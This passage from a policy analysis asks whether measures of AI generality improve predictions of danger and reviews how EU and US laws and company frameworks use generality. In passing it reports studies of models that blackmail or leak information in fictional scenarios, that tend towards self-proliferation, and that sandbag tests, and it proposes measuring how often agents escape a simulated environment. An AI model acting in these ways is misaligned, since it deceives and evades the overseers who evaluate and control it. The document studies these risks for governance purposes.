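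Time may also be a poor measure of difficulty in some domains. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that 76% of computer tasks that take a person over two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take under 30 minutes. It concluded that the trends from software carry over only partly. The problem is more extreme for video, where Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from video length would give it a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, so METR left video out of its main comparison. Including it could make a model look exceptionally good at video only because length is a poor measure of difficulty there.

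### Specialists, fine-tuned models and coding

Specialist systems show the clearest separation between generality and capability. AlphaFold can do almost nothing except predict protein structures, but it does this very well, and much better than many general language models with a far wider range of abilities.

Fine-tuning can separate generality from capability within one family of models. Huan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B that had fairly similar mathematics scores but very different breadth. Both versions started from the same model and trained in the same domain, so comparing them is close to an ideal check of whether generality varies at fixed capability. However, the check only works if capability means the peak score. The version that lost its other skills also has a lower mean score, so a regulator who already recorded the mean would have noticed the difference.

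Strong coding models are a less certain case. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The same update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The difference is partly explained by the fact that developers can use reinforcement learning more easily where a computer can check the answer. But if all leading models share this weakness, it makes them uneven without making any of them less general than its equally capable rivals.

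Published data rarely include specialist systems, which could show most clearly that generality and capability are separate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, counted 11 coding specialists among 12,668 main entries and no models fine-tuned for clinical, legal or educational work. Specialists that do appear in a general index may look unimpressive, as Epoch AI warns about its own index. That index also requires at least four benchmark results, which could exclude a system that performs only one kind of task.

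For a fair test, an evaluator therefore has to seek out specialists and fine-tuned models and compare each with two general models, one with a similar mean score and one with a similar peak score. The fine-tuned models are more useful cases because a regulator can recognise AlphaFold as narrow without a generality score, but a language model trained heavily on biology may still accept any request and handle most of them badly.

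## Checking whether generality improves predictions of danger

No published study appears to have tested whether a generality score improves predictions of danger when a system's capability is already known. The closest studies relate overall capability to hazard tests or measure how much AI models help people with biology. They give little reason to expect a broad generality score to predict danger better than tests of the specific abilities a harm requires.

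### A direct test

To measure how much generality improves predictions of danger, an evaluator fits one formula that uses capability alone and another that uses both capability and generality, then compares their predictions for systems left out of the fitting. The comparison must use left-out systems because adding a variable, even random noise, never makes a formula fit its own data worse.

In the invented example below, the outcome is the success rate at a simulated biological project. Breadth is the number of other domains (coding, planning and persuasion) in which a system reaches level 3.

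| Invented system | Role | Biology | Breadth | Actual success | Predicted from biology | Predicted from biology and breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fitting | 2 | 1 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| B | Fitting | 2 | 3 | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| C | Fitting | 4 | 1 | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| D | Fitting | 4 | 3 | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| E | Held out | 3 | 1 | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| F | Held out | 3 | 3 | 42% | 30% | 40% |
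| G | Held out | 5 | 2 | 63% | 60% | 60% |

The formulas that minimise the squared errors for systems A to D are:

success = 15 × biology − 15

success = 15 × biology + 10 × breadth − 35

For the three held-out systems, the average error falls from 7 percentage points to 3 when the formula includes breadth. This improvement could change a system's tier. If the tier started at 35% success, the biology formula would wrongly leave out system F, while the formula with breadth would include it.

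Even this result would not prove that breadth matters. If every system's planning score equaled its breadth, a formula based on biology and planning would make the same predictions as one based on biology and breadth. A fair comparison would therefore start with scores for all the abilities the project requires, then add generality. It would also need some broad systems that plan badly and some narrow ones that plan well.

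### Obstacles to running the test

Few real systems are available for this check. If the correlation between generality and danger is 0.3 after controlling for capability, an evaluator would need about 86 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so 86 real models would provide less evidence than 86 independent ones.

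Even more systems are needed if capability and generality are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, estimating generality's separate effect takes about five times as many systems as it would if the two were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3).

Scores for supposedly different abilities also overlap. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on capability tests of different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same concept. Safety tests that supposedly measured the same concept often ranked the models differently, so an evaluator who chose a different safety test as the outcome could reach a different conclusion about generality.

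Desai and colleagues also ran a check that resembles a test of added predictive value. For pairs of benchmarks, they tested whether two separate ability scores per model predicted hidden answers better than one shared score. But they hid a fifth of the individual answers rather than every answer from some models, so all the models contributed to the fitting, while a regulator needs predictions for models that were not part of it.

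The outcomes are also only stand-ins for harm. Catastrophic attacks are too rare to fit a formula to, so evaluators use benchmarks and simulations instead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. Generality might therefore improve predictions of written test scores without improving predictions of attacks.

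### Overall capability and hazard tests

Researchers have at least checked how closely scores on hazard tests follow overall capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the capability of 26 chat models with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It measured capability by the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, which explained 71% of the variance. More capable models scored higher on WMDP, with rank correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports these as negative because it counts hazardous knowledge as unsafe.) Training compute predicted WMDP scores about as well, with a correlation of 0.91 for biology.

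Correlations this high leave little for a generality score to explain. Capability accounts for about 77% of the variance in the models' biology ranks, so generality could explain at most the other 23%, and some of that is noise. The unexplained share is about 34% for chemistry and 26% for cybersecurity. However, the correlations are probably high partly because the tests have similar content. The 12 capability benchmarks include exams in medicine and general knowledge, so remembering facts helps a model on both sets of tests.

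WMDP is also a fairly weak measure of danger because it is more like a textbook exam. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as substantially more informative because it tests the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory.

Developers can deliberately lower a model's hazard scores while largely preserving its general capabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a training method that did this for WMDP scores. A test of hazardous knowledge would detect such a change, but a generality score would barely move. The review cautions that a lower score doesn't prove the model has completely lost the knowledge.

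For cyberattacks, the most relevant work is about forecasting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. The best one used a model's release date to predict its general capability component, then used that component to predict the benchmark score. A close second used Elo ratings, which are based on users' preferences between models' answers, in place of the component. The study also ran 17 models on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A single general number can evidently help forecast benchmark scores, but none of the six methods included a measure of breadth or a separate score for the relevant domain.

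Capability predicts a model's behaviour much less well than it predicts its knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on a public leaderboard. In the study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (a correlation of 0.67). Capability leaves much of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so generality has more room to improve these predictions. But there is no obvious reason why a model that is good at more subjects should take harmful actions more readily.

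*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a report published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how safety benchmarks could help identify models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for risks with large-scale effects on society. It argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. It proposes combining a general capability screen with targeted safety tests, which would be required for models used in high-risk domains even if they did poorly on the screen. The report does not test how well the screen or the targeted tests predict harm, and neither measures generality separately.

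In a companion report, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose using a single score, weighted by PCA, to identify the most capable general-purpose models. Given the WMDP correlations, this score would probably identify most general models with extensive hazardous knowledge. But like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it could miss a model specialized in biology.

### Adjusting for what models know

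Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used almost the right statistical design, but to study safety scores rather than generality. They tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, and gave each model a knowledge score based on a multi-subject exam and a graduate-level science exam.

They ranked the models by safety score, by knowledge and by an outcome from a separate test. They removed the part of the safety and outcome rankings that knowledge could predict, then correlated what was left. An evaluator could run the same analysis with a generality score in place of the safety score.

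One outcome was success at simulated retail customer-service tasks, which had a correlation of 0.60 with knowledge. None of the three safety scores with enough data added anything detectable, and the largest adjusted correlation was −0.23. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement. A study of generality with the same number of models would have the same problem.

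Small samples can also produce effects that aren't there. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A regulator should therefore be sceptical if a developer or campaigner uses a handful of models to argue that generality predicts danger.

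One safety score, AgentHarm, was a good predictor of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance was 0.72. Knowledge alone had a correlation of only 0.08. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is not surprising, but it shows how much better a closely related test can predict an outcome than a general score can.

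The knowledge exams do not test planning or tool use. If a generality score improved predictions after this adjustment, it might do so only because it captures those skills.

### Specialist tools and general models in biology

In biology, a dangerous capability could come from a specialist model, a general one, or a general model that operates specialist tools. Studies from 2026 provide some evidence on the last two but don't directly compare all three.

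General language models already outperform human specialists on some written tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model Beam scored 52% on the VCT, compared with 21.1% for human experts on the text-only questions. Beam tied for third among 13 models. The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. A protein-design program can't take the test because it can't read the questions, but it might do things that Beam can't. The VCT therefore can't be used to determine which kind of model is more dangerous.

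Giving a general model specialist tools seems to raise the risk. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) scored the biosecurity risk of mutations that language models proposed, first without tools and then after several rounds with biological design tools. The pooled risk score rose by about a third, from 0.359 to 0.475. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.21, and two other models' scores fell very slightly. Models that started with lower scores tended to gain more, which *DRYLAB-Bench* attributes to a ceiling set by the tools. If so, once a model can use the tools competently, their quality limits the danger more than the model's breadth does.

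In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models could operate such tools through a whole protein-design project. They gave 15 models a planning task and eight practical steps, with ten attempts at each. Seven models refused everything. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's chance of completing the project by multiplying its success rates on the eight steps.

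Average success rates can mislead. Over the eight steps, the two best models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 71% and 69%. But Gemini succeeded at least three times out of ten on every step, and its estimated chance of completing the project is 2.7%. There was one step at which Claude never fully succeeded, so its estimate is zero.

All eight steps belong to one domain, so this result seems to support measuring evenness only within a domain. A score for evenness across biology, law and coding would not have revealed Claude's weak step. The difference may also be luck. A model with a true success rate of 26% on a step would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. With a 26% success rate on that step, Claude's estimate would be 1.9%, close to Gemini's.

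The project also required more than one kind of skill. On the planning task, eleven human experts scored 0.55, while Claude and Gemini both scored 0.88. On the step that required running a design tool, the experts scored 0.86, the same as Claude and higher than Gemini's 0.76. A general model could therefore help an expert most with planning, even if the expert runs the software.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends choosing biology tests that match the steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. Such tests would usually be more informative than a generality score. To find out whether breadth improves the prediction, researchers would have to give the same biology tools to a broad model and a narrow agent trained only to use them, then compare the results. The studies described here tested only general models as the agent using the tools.

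### Trials with novices and experts

If breadth makes AI more dangerous by supplying skills that users lack, novices should benefit greatly from general models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit on computer-based tasks. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had language models and others had only the internet, and they worked on questions from eight biology benchmarks for up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

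The models often did even better on their own than the novices using them. Tests of a model alone can therefore overstate what an inexperienced user will achieve with it.

The benefits were much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with language models or with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

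AI did help people get further. The group with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. Many participants still struggled to get accurate answers for one of the tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits the idea that the weakest skill limits a project. A language model can supply knowledge, but the novice still needs steady hands and practice with the equipment. Both trials used models from 2025, and newer ones are clearly more capable, so the benefit could be larger now.

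There is less evidence about experts, who already have some of those practical skills. In a trial that OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy in planning a biological threat by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on planning tasks with its models and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. These results do not fit the idea that general models mainly help novices.

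Neither trial took place in a laboratory. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether randomised trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

These trials compared general models with the internet or other ordinary resources, so they cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of skill in biology. A better trial would give one group of novices a broad model and another group a narrow model that was equally good at biology. Researchers could make the narrow model by fine-tuning, as in the mathematics experiments by Huan and colleagues. If the group with the broad model did better, the researchers could check whether separate scores for planning and following instructions already explained the difference.

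### Loss of human control

Evaluators have even fewer tools for predicting loss of control. Vanschoren describes tests for this risk as at an early stage and gives METR's time horizon as the example. A long horizon is a plausible prerequisite for loss of control, because an agent that cannot complete long tasks without help would struggle to stay outside human control. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the horizon measures something closer to peak capability than to breadth.

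The Singapore document's list includes other prerequisites, such as persuasion and evading oversight. A model also needs some tendency to use these abilities against its operators, unless a person tells it to. *PropensityBench* found that models were consistently more prone to harmful behaviour in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves) than in the other areas it tested.

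Wang and colleagues tested a related tendency with fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. In a larger group of 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, so even its direction is uncertain. The study did not measure breadth.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of breadth on loss of control. Researchers could start by comparing agents that match on every prerequisite but differ in their ability in unrelated subjects such as medicine and law, and measuring how often each escapes from a simulated environment. That experiment would cover only sudden escapes, so evidence about a gradual loss of control would have to come from studying how organisations use AI over several years.

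## What current laws and company policies measure

Recent laws on advanced AI mostly use generality to decide which models they cover and other criteria to decide how strict the duties are. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, all follow this pattern. The EU AI Act also requires generality, but it is the only one of the four that lets breadth count towards a stricter tier. AI companies' safety frameworks instead set a threshold for each dangerous capability.

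| Rule | Does generality decide whether it applies? | What makes the duties stricter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, judged mainly by training compute and type of output | High capability, presumed from training compute; breadth can also count |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, but with no measure of it | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, in the same words as California | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |
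| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, in the same words as California | Developer's revenue and spending on AI |
| Company frameworks | Not explicitly | Particular dangerous capabilities |

None of these rules sets a minimum score for generality.

### The EU's definition

*General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must be able to build it into a variety of products. Models used only for research or prototyping are exempt until they reach the market.

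This defines breadth but doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, how well a model must do them, or when two tasks are distinct. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but aren't binding by themselves, give some guidance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics", which presumably means what the model can do.

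Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 98* instead treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

Neither condition concerns the range of tasks a model can do. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, learned by filling in missing parts of protein data. It has 98 billion parameters, almost a hundred times the minimum in Recital 98, but it works only with proteins.

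### Training compute and type of output

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced the parameter count with a two-part test. According to the Commission's summary, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

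An earlier Commission working paper used 10²² operations as a proxy for both generality and capability, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The final threshold is ten times higher, which matters for small language models. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach the draft threshold and 17 trillion to reach the final one.

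Phi-2, a language model Microsoft released in 2023, falls between the two. It has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Phi-2 can write code, answer questions and solve simple mathematics problems. It would count as general under Recital 98 and the working paper but not under the final test, although its range of abilities is the same in each case.

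The condition on output does more than the compute threshold to exclude specialized models. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, but it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which supports a wider range of tasks than any other type of output.

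That reasoning is weaker for image generators. The Commission counts them as general-purpose because people can use pictures for many purposes, which is breadth of use more than breadth of ability. An image generator would probably do badly on the ability test that Burden and colleagues designed for the same definition, since it can't answer logic questions in words.

Both parts of the test are only indicative, because a model that passes may do too narrow a set of tasks to meet the definition, and one that fails may be unusually broad and still meet it. The Commission's examples of excluded models include one that only transcribes speech, one that plays chess or video games, and one that models the weather. The game-playing and weather models generate the wrong type of output. The transcription model generates text, so the Commission has to exclude it based on what it can do. Transcription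 is an easy case, but the guidelines provide no score for harder ones, such as a language model trained heavily on biology.

The test seems to have stayed the same since 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, and only the 2025 document covers the scope of the duties for general-purpose models.

### The EU's stricter tier

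Under the EU AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and transparency requirements, with some exceptions for open-source models. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A model can enter this tier under Article 51 by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can still argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk.

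The definition doesn't settle whether a model has to match the best models overall or only in one domain. A new model that equals the leaders in coding but is mediocre at everything else would have high-impact capabilities if the test is peak capability, but not if it is average capability. The PCA-weighted score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed would fit the second reading. The standard also rises as the leading models improve, while the presumption stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it.

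The Commission can also put a model in the stricter tier by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered users

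The entry on benchmarks includes the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, which is breadth, and its adaptability to new and distinct tasks, which is close to transfer. It also includes autonomy and access to tools. This is the clearest place in any of these laws where generality could make a model's duties stricter. However, the Annex gives these factors no weights or minimum values, so the Commission could designate a broad model without measuring its breadth. For instance, it could rely on market reach, which the Annex presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users.

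A specialist model can fall in the stricter tier only if it counts as general-purpose. An expert-level protein-design model that generates no language would fall outside both tiers, however dangerous it was, though the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses might apply to products built with it.

### One definition in three American texts

The two state laws and the federal bill all define a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

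Unlike the EU's definition, these conditions don't require competence. They concern the training data, the developer's aims and what the model could become, so the hypothetical small generalist, which is mediocre at everything, could satisfy all three. The compute threshold is therefore needed to exclude weak models, and it serves as a proxy for capability. The words "broad", "generality" and "wide range" cover generality.

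The definition clearly covers chatbots and excludes protein models, but a developer might dispute the cases in between. For example, a company that fine-tunes a frontier model until it answers only questions about biology could argue that it designed the new version for a single subject. A regulator could reply that the new version inherited its broad training data and that anyone with access to its weights could adapt it again. Testing the new version on other subjects would help settle the dispute, but the definition doesn't require it.

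In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature attributes possible catastrophes to the capabilities of advanced systems and does not claim that generality itself is dangerous. A committee analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls frontier models "highly generalizable" but blames the risk on "their immense capabilities". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also mostly covers specific abilities, starting with expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A specialist biology model might provide that help, but SB 53 would not cover it.

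According to SB 53's findings, foundation models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and new legislation may then be necessary. An earlier version of the bill covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, in part by excluding these models. The law's whistleblower protections still use generality without that threshold. They cover warnings about any foundation model from a frontier developer, so an employee could report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

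Once a model is covered, the developer's size determines most of the additional duties. In California, only companies with revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Every frontier developer there must publish a report with each new frontier model, listing the model's languages, types of output and intended uses. This report gives the public some information about the model's breadth but has no effect on its tier.

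New York has made a similar change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would add a third level. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continually. Two equally capable and general models could therefore face different scrutiny because one developer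 had spent more.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power depends on danger rather than on the developer's size, but it applies only to frontier models, so generality still limits which models it covers. The Secretary could not suspend a specialist biology model, even after finding that it posed the same risk.

A bill that was referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026 would block states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency and incident reporting (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its sponsors name the California and New York laws as targets. If the bill passed, the shared definition would matter even more, because states would have less room to add their own rules.

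Senators have worked on a separate bill that would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to a September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). At the time, the negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether a model would also have to be general to be covered.

### A stricter threshold for biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated some narrow models more strictly than general ones. It required companies to report on the training and security of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

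The order did use breadth to define a "dual-use foundation model", since the model had to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. But its compute thresholds, which applied until the government set more detailed ones, covered any model that exceeded them, however narrow. ESM3's training compute was about ten times the biological threshold. ESM3 would not be a foundation model under SB 53, which requires a model to be trained on a broad data set.

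The lower threshold reflected the concern about specialist biological tools, but it was crude. The type of training data shows which domain a model is likely to know, but not whether the model can help with a weapon or only predict how harmless proteins fold. The threshold could also miss a general model that learned biology from textbooks and scientific papers, since biological sequences would be a small part of its training data.

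### Company frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let companies choose their own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must follow that framework. The thresholds may have several tiers. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither law requires a generality threshold, but a company that added one to its framework would be legally required to apply it.

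The companies instead set thresholds for particular dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate scales for different dangers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for the automation of AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also addressed models that might undermine human control.

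Breadth can still matter if a threshold describes a whole job. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That job requires coding, planning experiments and interpreting results, so a system with only one of these skills would not reach the threshold. But the threshold covers only that job, so a system could reach it without being able to do legal work.

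General capability has mainly served as a reason to test a model again. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, and defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the compute. The policy also called for a new assessment after six months of improvements through fine-tuning and similar techniques. Under its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

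Reaching one of these triggers led to tests for dangerous capabilities, and the tests decided the model's tier. This is a reasonable use of a general measure, because overall capability was closely correlated with hazardous knowledge in the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied. However, a compute trigger can miss fine-tuning that greatly improves a model in biology, since such fine-tuning can use little additional compute. A time-based trigger would eventually lead to tests, but perhaps only after months of use.

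### Compute as a stand-in for generality

The EU uses training compute as evidence of two different things. Above 10²³ operations, it helps to show that a model is general, and above 10²⁵ it is evidence that the model is highly capable. Any model that passes the second threshold also passes the first, so compute cannot identify a capable specialist. Compute alone therefore fails the first test for a generality threshold, because the proxy for generality cannot vary while the proxy for capability stays fixed. Only the condition on a model's output can separate generality from capability.

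Training compute alone can also overstate or understate a model's generality. ESM3 used over 40 times as much compute as Phi-2, but Phi-2 can attempt a far wider range of tasks. Additional training can make a model narrower, as happened to the Qwen model that Huan and colleagues trained on worked mathematics solutions. Under SB 53, the compute for that kind of training would count towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so the model would move closer to coverage as it became less general.

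The Commission's guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, but regulators will probably hear mostly about models that developers want to exclude. A developer whose specialist model is wrongly classified as general has a good reason to object and the evidence to support its case, while the developer of a broad model that falls below the threshold has little reason to tell anyone.

The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer would know from the plan that the EU's stricter tier was likely to apply. The developer could not score the model's generality until there was a model to test, and by then might already be using it internally.

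Compute is also harder to dispute or manipulate. Sandbagging can lower a model's test scores, but it doesn't change how much computation its training used. An auditor can check a developer's figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Some disagreements remain, such as whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but they are narrower than those over which abilities make a model general.

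California has written similar priorities into law. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and frontier developers every year. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, and fairly well on the third if outsiders can see the developer's records. A generality score would do worse on all three. The annual review doesn't cover the definition of a foundation model, which contains the wording on generality, so that wording could stay the same while the compute threshold changes.

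The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold would be less flexible. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but could raise the threshold by regulation and not lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations became as dangerous as today's frontier models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

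Training compute is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine than as evidence of how general they are. A regulator could require developers to give early notice when a model passes a compute threshold, then base its tier on tests of the finished model. This would still miss specialist models trained with little compute, unless the regulator set a lower threshold for dangerous domains, as the 2023 US executive order on AI did for biology.

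## Designing a threshold that uses generality

Once a regulator can score finished models for capability and generality, it has to decide how to use the scores. It could ignore generality and set tiers by peak capability alone. It could make generality an entry condition, so that capability tiers apply only to general systems. It could combine the two scores into one, or it could put specialist and general systems on separate tracks, each with its own duties.

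### Four designs applied to three systems

The table applies one version of each design to the invented systems. Breadth is the number of the four domains (biology, coding, planning and persuasion) in which a system reaches level 2. Strict duties might include independent tests for dangerous abilities, while basic duties might require only documentation.

| Design | Cut-offs | Specialist (5, 1, 1, 1) | Small generalist (2, 2, 2, 2) | Broad advanced system (5, 5, 4, 4) |
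|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak capability only | Strict at level 4 in any domain | Strict | None | Strict |
| Generality as entry condition | Basic at a breadth of 3; strict if any domain also reaches level 4 | None | Basic | Strict |
| Combined score | Strict if peak plus breadth is 7 or more | None | None | Strict |
| Separate tracks | General track at a breadth of 3, otherwise specialist track; strict on either at level 4 in any domain | Strict, specialist track | None | Strict, general track |

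The entry condition does worst in this example, because it misses the specialist and burdens the small generalist, which is not expert at anything. Raising the entry level from 2 to 3 would exempt the small generalist, but no entry level above 1 would cover the specialist. The EU AI Act uses an entry condition, which makes more sense for the Act's basic duties than for its strict ones, because companies that build products on a general model need documentation even if the model is mediocre.

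With the combined score, the specialist gets 5 + 1 and the small generalist gets 2 + 4. Both total 6, so no cut-off can treat them differently. A cut-off of 7 misses the specialist, and a cut-off of 6 puts strict duties on both. Counting the peak twice would separate them, by 11 to 8, but would not work for some other systems. A specialist with a peak of 4 would score 9, while a generalist at level 3 in everything would score 10. Any cut-off that covers this specialist would also cover the generalist, which is less capable where the specialist is strong.

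A threshold based on peak capability and one with separate tracks put the same systems under strict duties, but the duties differ. A specialist track can concentrate on one kind of misuse, while a general track can also require tests for loss of control and unexpected abilities. Both designs need a list of dangerous domains, because a rule that covered expertise in any domain would put strict duties on a chess program.

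### Aguirre's tiers

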